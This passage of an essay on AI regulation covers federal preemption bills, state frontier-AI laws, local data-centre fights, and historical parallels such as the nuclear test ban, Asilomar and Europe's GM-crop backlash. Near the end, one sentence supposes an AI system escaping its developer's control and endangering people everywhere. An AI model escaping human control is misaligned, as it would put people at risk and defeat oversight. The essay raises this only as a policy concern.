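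On 4 June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft that would suspend state AI laws for three years and, in return, create a federal framework, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would also write some existing federal AI programmes into law, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. Within two weeks, 203 lawmakers from 42 states had signed a letter opposing the suspension. One of them, Doug Fiefia of Utah, later said that "three years is a lifetime in AI", as Keith reported.

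On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill that took the audits and transparency reports from the larger draft, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). It would stop states from adding duties for developers on three subjects only: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. State laws on children, and on businesses that use AI, would stand.

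Trahan proposed a much bigger change on 19 November, two weeks after her party won the House. Her "floor preemption" would replace weaker state laws with the federal law and leave stronger ones in force. Lau and colleagues report that her rewrite would also make developers disclose their use of AI to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, and she may go ahead without him.

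Each proposal in Congress has asked the states to give up less than the one before. In 2025 they would have lost most of their AI laws for ten years and received nothing in return. By late 2026 the leading bill would let them keep any law that was strong enough. Public pressure probably explains part of this change, but the last step came when Trahan's party gained seats, and people voted for the party for many reasons.

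Under a federal floor, someone must also decide which law is stronger. Suppose the federal rule required yearly audits and incident reports within ten days. Illinois requires similar audits, while New York has a 72-hour reporting deadline but no audits. A judge could find New York's law stronger overall, weaker overall, or stronger only on the deadline, and companies would presumably argue for whichever answer suited them. OpenAI's alternative would avoid that dispute by basing a federal law on the three state laws and then preempting state rules on the same frontier risks.

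The president's order hasn't overridden any state law, but pressure on individual states has worked better. xAI, Musk's AI company, and the Justice Department both challenged Colorado's 2024 AI Act in court. Before any judge had ruled, the state replaced it with a law based mainly on notices to the public, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center complained that the new law dropped important testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast. The lawsuits may only have sped up the change, because Governor Jared Polis had asked for changes when he signed the original.

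A single White House letter may have been enough to stop an AI bill in Utah. Fiefia's bill, which would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, passed a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable. The bill died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) adds that Fiefia then beat a sitting Republican senator in a June primary, with 69.5% of the vote. He plans to reintroduce the bill. Voters may have had other reasons to choose him, but opposing the White House on AI evidently didn't prevent him from winning a Republican primary.

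As of December 2026, states can still enforce their AI laws. The FTC's statement on preemption is only a proposal, and the full text of Trahan's rewrite isn't public. At a debate on 1 December, neither Fiefia nor Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center expected a comprehensive federal law within a year. Matt Schruers, who represents technology companies, expected some movement but doubted it would be comprehensive.

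### Are public coalitions better at blocking?

Leicht's account of the moratorium implies that public coalitions are better at blocking laws than at making them. Bannon and the trade unions could agree that Congress shouldn't cancel state AI laws, but they would have struggled to write an AI law together. In California and New York, public campaigns got strong bills as far as the governor, but the strongest clauses didn't become law.

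But Baumgartner and colleagues found that blocking a policy is easier than passing one, whoever is trying. The companies that opposed SB 1047 only had to persuade one governor, and the White House stopped Fiefia's bill without mobilizing the public. Evidence for Leicht's claim would have to show that public coalitions are worse than quiet ones at passing laws. No quiet effort, including Leicht's grand bargain, has yet produced an American statute on frontier models, while three states have enacted frontier AI laws after open legislative votes since September 2025.

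Blocking a federal provision can also protect state laws that are still being written. Newsom signed SB 53 three months after the Senate removed the moratorium on state AI laws. If the moratorium had survived, California might have been unable to enforce SB 53 until 2035. Bannon's campaign against the moratorium therefore helped protect SB 53's 15-day deadline for incident reports, though that probably wasn't his aim.

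Leicht's claim therefore holds up better for how good a law is than for whether it passes. Public pressure helped pass frontier AI laws, but it didn't preserve the ban on dangerous releases in either state that tried one. Quiet bargaining removed that ban in New York, so campaigners who want strong text need to stay involved after the vote, when most of their supporters no longer are.

### Data centres

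Local opponents of data centres have won more often than anyone campaigning on AI models. Data Center Watch, which tracks this opposition, counted $64 billion of American projects that residents helped block or delay between May 2024 and March 2025. Delays accounted for most of the total.

Protest in Tucson, Arizona, changed the design and site of a large data centre but didn't stop the company from building. Residents packed public meetings about the centre, called Project Blue, which would have used a great deal of water in a desert. In August 2025 the city council voted unanimously against it. The developer then changed the cooling system to use much less water and went ahead on land outside the city.

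Four months later the council in Chandler, near Phoenix, unanimously rejected another one, despite lobbying by former US senator Kyrsten Sinema. She had warned city officials that federal preemption was coming and that they should approve the project while they could still set conditions.

Pressure works here because the decision is small and the people making it live nearby. A council needs only a majority, and its members meet angry residents around town. It can refuse permission under existing zoning rules, without designing a new system of regulation. These advantages mostly disappear for frontier safety, because a council can rule on noise, water and land but cannot order tests on a model that a company trains in another state.

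Enough refusals could still slow AI by limiting the supply of computing power, which some people who want a pause would welcome. But councils that block data centres rarely distinguish between those that train frontier models and those that store people's photos. Abbott's halt to new permits in Texas didn't make that distinction either. Butler told the December panel that voters increasingly connect data centres with AI and surveillance. If he is right, campaigners may be able to direct some of the anger about data centres at the models, though the 2026 ballot measures didn't do so.

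### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposal

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium on building new AI data centres, to last until Congress passed safeguards covering AI safety, workers and the effects on local communities. Sanders has often repeated scientists' warnings about losing control of AI, so frontier safety was part of his argument for the bill.

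Their idea was to use anger about electricity bills to win support for the moratorium, and then make companies that wanted to build again accept laws on safety and jobs, which are harder to win. This partly answers Leicht's worry that voters angry about bills will settle for a law that does nothing about dangerous models, because Congress would have to deal with safety before construction resumed. But companies losing money every month would press for the quickest law that met the condition, so Congress might deal with safety badly.

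The proposal got plenty of attention but hasn't become law. Tucson's council could block a data centre by voting no, but blocking all of them nationally requires a bill with sixty votes in the Senate and the signature of a president who wants more data centres. If Democrats control the House from January, they could give the proposal a hearing, but it would still need those Senate votes and the president's signature.

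### How far each measure got

| Measure | Stage reached | Who supplied the pressure | Who wrote the text | In force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Passed, then vetoed | Scientists, actors and safety groups for it; companies and members of Congress against | Wiener and safety groups, with changes from Anthropic | Nothing |
| California's SB 53 | Signed | Supporters of the vetoed bill; a governor who had promised to act | Wiener, drawing on the governor's experts | All main duties, since January 2026 |
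| New York's RAISE Act | Signed, then rewritten | Its sponsors and parents for it; industry against | Hochul, mostly from California's text, with the sponsors' additions | Nothing until January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed | State lawmakers and advocates, with little resistance at the end | Legislators, building on the other two states | Nothing until January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| Ten-year moratorium | Removed by the Senate | State officials, Bannon, child-safety groups, unions and musicians against it | Republicans in Congress | Nothing |
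| Executive Order 14365 | Signed | Technology companies and the president's advisers | White House | The order, which overrides no state law by itself |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced | Companies for one national rule; state lawmakers against losing theirs | Obernolte and Trahan, now Trahan alone | Nothing |
| Local data-centre limits | Adopted in many places | Residents | Councils and local campaigners | Many bans and restrictions, few of them about AI models |
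| National data-centre moratorium | Proposed | Opponents of data centres and critics of the industry | Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez | Nothing |

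## How earlier technologies came under control

New York's and Illinois's AI laws haven't taken effect yet, so nobody can say whether they will last. Governments began trying to control nuclear weapons and genetic engineering decades ago, and some of those efforts have ended. Voters hardly noticed one of them, the American programme to secure Soviet weapons. The ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere followed years of public fear. Scientists wrote the first rules on gene splicing before the public became involved, and European shoppers and protesters later turned their governments against genetically modified crops.

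### Securing Soviet weapons

In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried and failed to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev. The Soviet Union had about 27,000 nuclear weapons, and it wasn't clear who would control them if the country broke up. Sam Nunn, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, met Gorbachev soon afterwards and decided that America had to help. He and Les Aspin, his counterpart in the House, proposed using defence money to secure the weapons and to send humanitarian aid. The White House gave them little support, many colleagues saw the plan as foreign aid to an old enemy, and Nunn and Aspin withdrew it in mid-November.

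Less than two weeks later, the Senate passed a similar plan by 86 votes to eight. *Nunn-Lugar Report* (Soskis, 2013) collects accounts of what happened in between. On 19 November David Hamburg, who ran the Carnegie Corporation, a foundation, brought several experts to meet Nunn and the Republican senator Richard Lugar. One of the experts, Ashton Carter of Harvard, had just finished a study of how Soviet control over the weapons might fail. Carter stayed behind to draft a bill with the senators' staff, and two days later he briefed 16 senators over breakfast. Several senators who had opposed the first plan changed their minds. President George H. W. Bush signed the law in December, about two weeks before the Soviet Union ceased to exist.

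Carter's study was not the only thing that changed between the failed first plan and the second, although some accounts treat the first plan as a control showing that the study made the difference. The second plan also had a Republican sponsor and concentrated more on weapons, and either change could have won votes. Soviet officials and analysts were in Washington asking for help, too. Soskis thinks Nunn might have passed something similar without the study, though almost certainly not as fast.

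Hamburg could arrange the meeting because his foundation had spent years bringing arms experts and politicians together, and Carter had often met both senators that way. This closely matches what Charbel-Raphael recommends, since the experts had earned trust and finished their research before the policy window opened. They also had an easier task than most AI advisers because no industry stood to lose money, and American companies earned some by doing the work.

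The programme survived the change of president in 1993 partly because its designers joined the new government. William Perry, another of the experts at the November meeting, became defence secretary, and Carter ran the programme at the Pentagon. The Cato Institute paper *Nunn-Lugar Act* called it wasteful and dangerous, but by 2009 it had helped to eliminate 7,514 nuclear warheads and 768 long-range missiles. Russia let the main agreement lapse in 2013 and ended most of the remaining cooperation the following year. American voters never turned against the programme, but it needed the Russian government's consent to continue in Russia.

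### Fallout and the test ban

America, Britain and the Soviet Union exploded 231 nuclear weapons in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). One American test in 1954 was nearly twice as powerful as expected, and its fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. By 1959 radioactive strontium was turning up in American wheat and milk. SANE, a campaign group founded in 1957, ran newspaper advertisements and held a rally for thousands at Madison Square Garden in New York. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) reports that 77% of Americans in late 1959 wanted to continue the temporary halt in testing that had begun in 1958.

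Public fear put a nuclear test ban on the agenda, and the Soviet government helped. President Eisenhower complained in 1954 that "everybody seems to think that we're skunks", and his secretary of state worried about losing allies. In March 1958 the Soviets announced that they would stop testing, which put Eisenhower under great pressure to do the same.

Scientists then had to work out whether each side could catch the other cheating. Experts from East and West met in Geneva that summer and agreed that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons, about a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Months later, American officials announced that underground tests were much harder to distinguish from earthquakes than the experts had thought. The officials were wrong because air force analysts had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes.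 The analysts' work was so secret that nobody found the error for several years, and until then the error made the negotiations harder. Leicht worries that secrecy could cause the same problem with lists of dangerous AI models.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made both governments keener on a treaty, but they still couldn't agree on inspections. The Americans wanted eight to ten a year, though President Kennedy would have considered five or six. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered two or three. He later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was.

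Private messages between the leaders helped revive the talks. One messenger was Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and one of SANE's first two chairmen. According to Peace and Health Blog's *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons-Free World* (2023), he eased Khrushchev's suspicions of Kennedy and helped write Kennedy's conciliatory speech of June 1963. The blog comes from the peace movement and may exaggerate his part, but Burr and Montford also credit secret messages and the speech. They add that Kennedy badly wanted to stop other countries, especially China, from getting the bomb, a motive that had little to do with fallout.

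In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It allowed underground tests, which the American military wanted to continue. Nobody could yet verify a ban on those tests to the Americans' satisfaction. John McCone, the head of the agency that made America's bombs, had suggested a similar compromise in January 1959, but the secretary of state told him it was politically impossible because the world would blame America for abandoning a complete ban. Public opinion sustained the demand for a complete ban for four years but couldn't get the American and Soviet governments to agree to one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, America's top military officers, supported the treaty after the White House accepted their conditions on further testing, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

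The campaign then collapsed. Only 25 delegates came to the Student Peace Union's convention in the spring of 1964, and the group disbanded. In 1959, 64% of Americans had named war as the country's most urgent problem, but by 1965 only 16% did. Boyer notes that America carried out more tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before. The comparison is a little unfair, since the earlier period included a halt of almost three years, but the treaty plainly didn't slow the arms race. The physicist Bernard Feld called the treaty an "ecological blessing" and "an arms-control disaster".

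Leicht's theory explains this well. People were frightened of strontium in their children's milk, and their governments removed that danger without giving up the weapons. The danger was real, though. A tentative government study in 2001 estimated that fallout may have killed more than 11,000 Americans. None of the treaty's three original signatories has tested in the atmosphere since 1963, though France and China, which refused to sign, did so for years. The United States signed a ban on all tests in 1996 but has never ratified it.

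### Scientists and citizens on gene splicing

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists make by joining DNA from different organisms. In 1974 leading biologists asked colleagues to pause some experiments with it, because nobody knew whether an altered bacterium might cause disease. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how to resume them.

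The organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, which left the technical question of how to contain the organisms. The scientists voted to keep the ban on the most worrying experiments and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of medical research, to set safety levels for the rest. They also wanted researchers to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Time's *Doomsday* reported that the scientists left thinking they had calmed the public, but that newspapers then printed scare headlines. Two months later Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings.

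NIH published its guidelines on 23 June 1976. They applied to work that NIH paid for, and a laboratory that ignored them could lose its NIH funding. On the same day, residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, packed their city hall to discuss Harvard's plans for a new gene-splicing laboratory, which a local newspaper had exposed. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, told the scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet", because most people in the room didn't understand their abbreviations (MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976)). At a second hearing, in July, the council voted five to four for a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, and later extended it by three months.

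The council also created a review board of local residents, including a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company and a nun who worked as a nurse. Cambridge Day reports that none of them had done biological research. They met twice a week for four months and heard both sides. In December they unanimously recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines, with additions such as compulsory safety training and a city biohazards committee. The council adopted these rules in February 1977, and even Vellucci, who had wanted a ban, voted for them (The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay*).

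The Cambridge case suggests that public involvement need not produce bad technical rules. Public pressure led to a moratorium, and a few residents with time to study the subject then wrote rules quite close to the experts' version. They also extended oversight to work that NIH didn't fund. When the council renewed the rules in 1981, the debate was about private companies, and one councillor said that industry couldn't be left to regulate itself. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology, so the rules evidently didn't drive companies away.

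Congress never passed a national law on recombinant DNA research. Its members introduced at least a dozen bills between 1976 and 1979, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. The first came from the NIH director's staff and would mainly have preempted local rules for a limited time. Kennedy wanted a federal commission to license laboratories. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015) reports that his bill died in a House committee, partly because two chairmen disliked each other. Biologists had lobbied hard against strict laws, and in New York they persuaded the governor to veto one that the legislature had already passed. By 1977 many biologists thought the experiments were safer than they had first feared.

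The failure of the national bills may have done little harm. No accident of the kind people feared has occurred, and NIH repeatedly relaxed its guidelines as evidence accumulated, though they are still in force. A detailed statute would have been harder to correct if the fears proved exaggerated, but it would have protected people better if they proved right.

### Europe turns against modified crops

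Few Europeans in the 1980s knew what genetic modification was. In March 1996, the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people through beef. The first shipments of genetically modified crops reached Europe that year, and scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep in February 1997. Press coverage of the crops grew and became more hostile, although neither mad cow disease nor Dolly had anything to do with them. *Go Mobilize*, Charlie Harrison's 2023 study of what the European protests can teach about pausing AI, reports that opposition to the crops rose between 1996 and 1999 from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain.

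Campaigners used this mood well. Friends of the Earth handed out leaflets and pressed supermarkets to drop genetically modified ingredients. The British chain Iceland did so in March 1998, and other major European chains had followed by the spring of 1999. Activists also destroyed test fields, often in secret, and the number of European field trials fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. Harrison found no protest in the late 1990s that drew tens of thousands of people. O'Brien's *If You Plant It, They Will Come* reports that even a London march in October 2003 drew only about 1,000.

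Several governments banned crops that the EU had approved, and in June 1999 five of them refused to allow new approvals. The EU approved no new modified crop for sale between October 1998 and May 2004, although no law required this moratorium. Harrison uses a narrower definition and dates it from 1999 to 2002. Worldwide sales of modified seed had grown from about $75 million in 1995 to $2.3 billion in 1999, but companies such as Monsanto lost most of the rich European market. By 2018 European farmers were growing less than 100,000 hectares of modified crops, compared with over 70 million in the United States.

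Europe's policy on genetically modified crops did not fit the evidence on risk well. In 2010 the European Commission reviewed more than 130 research projects and concluded that these crops were not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred ones. A reader of *Go Mobilize* complained that it hardly mentioned this, and Harrison agreed that Europe had overregulated. Opponents had other reasons too, such as the power of seed companies and a feeling that the technology was morally wrong, and voters are entitled to act on those. But EU law presented the approvals as a judgement about safety. Under a later and more honest agreement, the Commission would decide on scientific advice whether a crop was safe, and national governments could then refuse to allow its cultivation on other grounds, as Genetic Literacy Project's *Former Greenpeace UK bucks NGOs opposition to GM crops, endorses some GMOs*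 explains.

The rules have also been hard to correct. A 2001 law came to cover crops made with newer gene-editing methods, and the Commission didn't propose easing the rules for them until 2023.

### Harrison's lessons for pausing AI

Harrison asked whether protests could bring about a pause in American AI development within about five years, and thought it possible but difficult. Harrison based this on 70 to 80 hours of research into genetically modified crops, a survey of six historians, and only about ten hours of research into protest movements in general. Harrison also discloses having taken part in AI protests.

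Some of Harrison's reasons for optimism still hold, since small protests can get attention and the public is worried. But Harrison also thought in 2023 that AI companies probably spent less on lobbying than the biotechnology industry had, and warned that this might change. American biotechnology companies spent over $140 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2003. Leading the Future raised almost as much for the 2026 elections alone.

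Harrison considered the lack of political allies the biggest obstacle. Green parties were part of several European governments when those governments turned against genetically modified crops. By contrast, it was unclear in 2023 whether any politician in power supported an AI pause. Politicians such as Sanders and Sobel have since proposed strong restrictions, but neither belongs to a government that could impose them.

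*Go Mobilize* also distinguishes a *warning shot*, an incident that demonstrates a technology's danger, from a *trigger event*, which shocks the public into action but may not demonstrate that danger. Mad cow disease was a trigger event for opposition to genetically modified crops. Similarly, an AI campaign might grow because of mass layoffs while the public overlooks the models' most dangerous abilities. The attack on Hugging Face was a warning shot, but Americans' votes on AI have so far been mainly about data centres.

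European campaigners had a legal advantage that Harrison underplays in his comparison. Nobody could sell a new genetically modified crop in the EU without approval, so opponents could stop the industry by getting a few governments to withhold approval. American law doesn't require a licence to train or release an AI model, so campaigners who want a pause need a new law.

Harrison expected little help from American states because a company could move from California to Texas. That now looks slightly too pessimistic. In Europe, conflicting national rules led companies to support a common EU standard, and OpenAI has similarly asked for a federal law based on three states' rules. But those rules are far weaker than a pause.

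Harrison advises campaigners to talk about injustice and the companies responsible for it, because arguments about probabilities don't move people to act. The European campaign suggests that this can work whether or not the underlying fear is justified, so campaigners who take the advice need another way to check that they are asking for the right thing.

### Comparing the four

| Stage | Soviet weapons | Test ban | Gene splicing | Modified crops |
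|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the agenda | Soviet visitors, experts and two senators | Fallout, protest and Soviet diplomacy | Biologists, then a local newspaper | Campaigners and food scares |
| Writing the text | Senate staff and Carter | Diplomats | Scientists and NIH; Cambridge residents | EU and national officials |
| Adoption | Act of Congress | Treaty | NIH guidelines and a city ordinance | Refused approvals, then stricter EU laws |
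| Enforcement | Pentagon contracts | Each country's own monitoring | Threat to funding; city committee | No sale without approval |
| Survival | Over 20 years in Russia | Still in force | Still in force, much relaxed | Few crops grown today |

Only the European campaign imposed a large cost on an industry that fought back. It needed the most public pressure and produced the least precise policy. Culpepper and Leicht would each predict roughly this, but four cases can't establish a rule. All four are well known because they led to action, and a fairer sample would include warnings that officials or voters ignored. Choosing other cases would also have changed the pattern. The American chip controls were made quietly even though they were costly to Nvidia, and Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 set a precise legal target after a big public campaign.

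A crisis helped in three of the cases. The failed coup in Moscow alarmed a few senators, the missile crisis frightened the negotiators themselves, and mad cow disease frightened shoppers. There was no disaster in the case of gene splicing, where the scientists acted on a danger they had only imagined. People worried about frontier AI want governments to do the same.

AI companies would be harder to control in this way than those scientists were. NIH could threaten biologists because it paid for their work, and the governments that signed the 1963 test ban owned the bombs. Private companies build frontier AI with their own money, so an official who wants them to stop needs a law, a contract they value or some other threat. A meeting of scientists like Asilomar could still write good rules, but many attendees would work for companies that lose money by obeying them.

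Checking whether countries are keeping an AI agreement may also be harder. Aircraft and ground stations could detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere from far away, so the superpowers could agree to ban such tests without inspectors. Satellite photos can show a data centre but not what model is training inside it. Europe could also reject genetically modified crops while America planted them, because crops growing in America posed no danger to people in Europe. If an AI system escaped its developer's control in one country, people everywhere might be at risk.

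Negotiators spent almost five years on the test ban, and the bombs of 1963 still worked much like those of 1958. AI companies release more capable models every few months, so a rule that took five years to negotiate could describe systems that nobody uses any more. The Cambridge review board needed only four months, but it started with guidelines that experts had already written.
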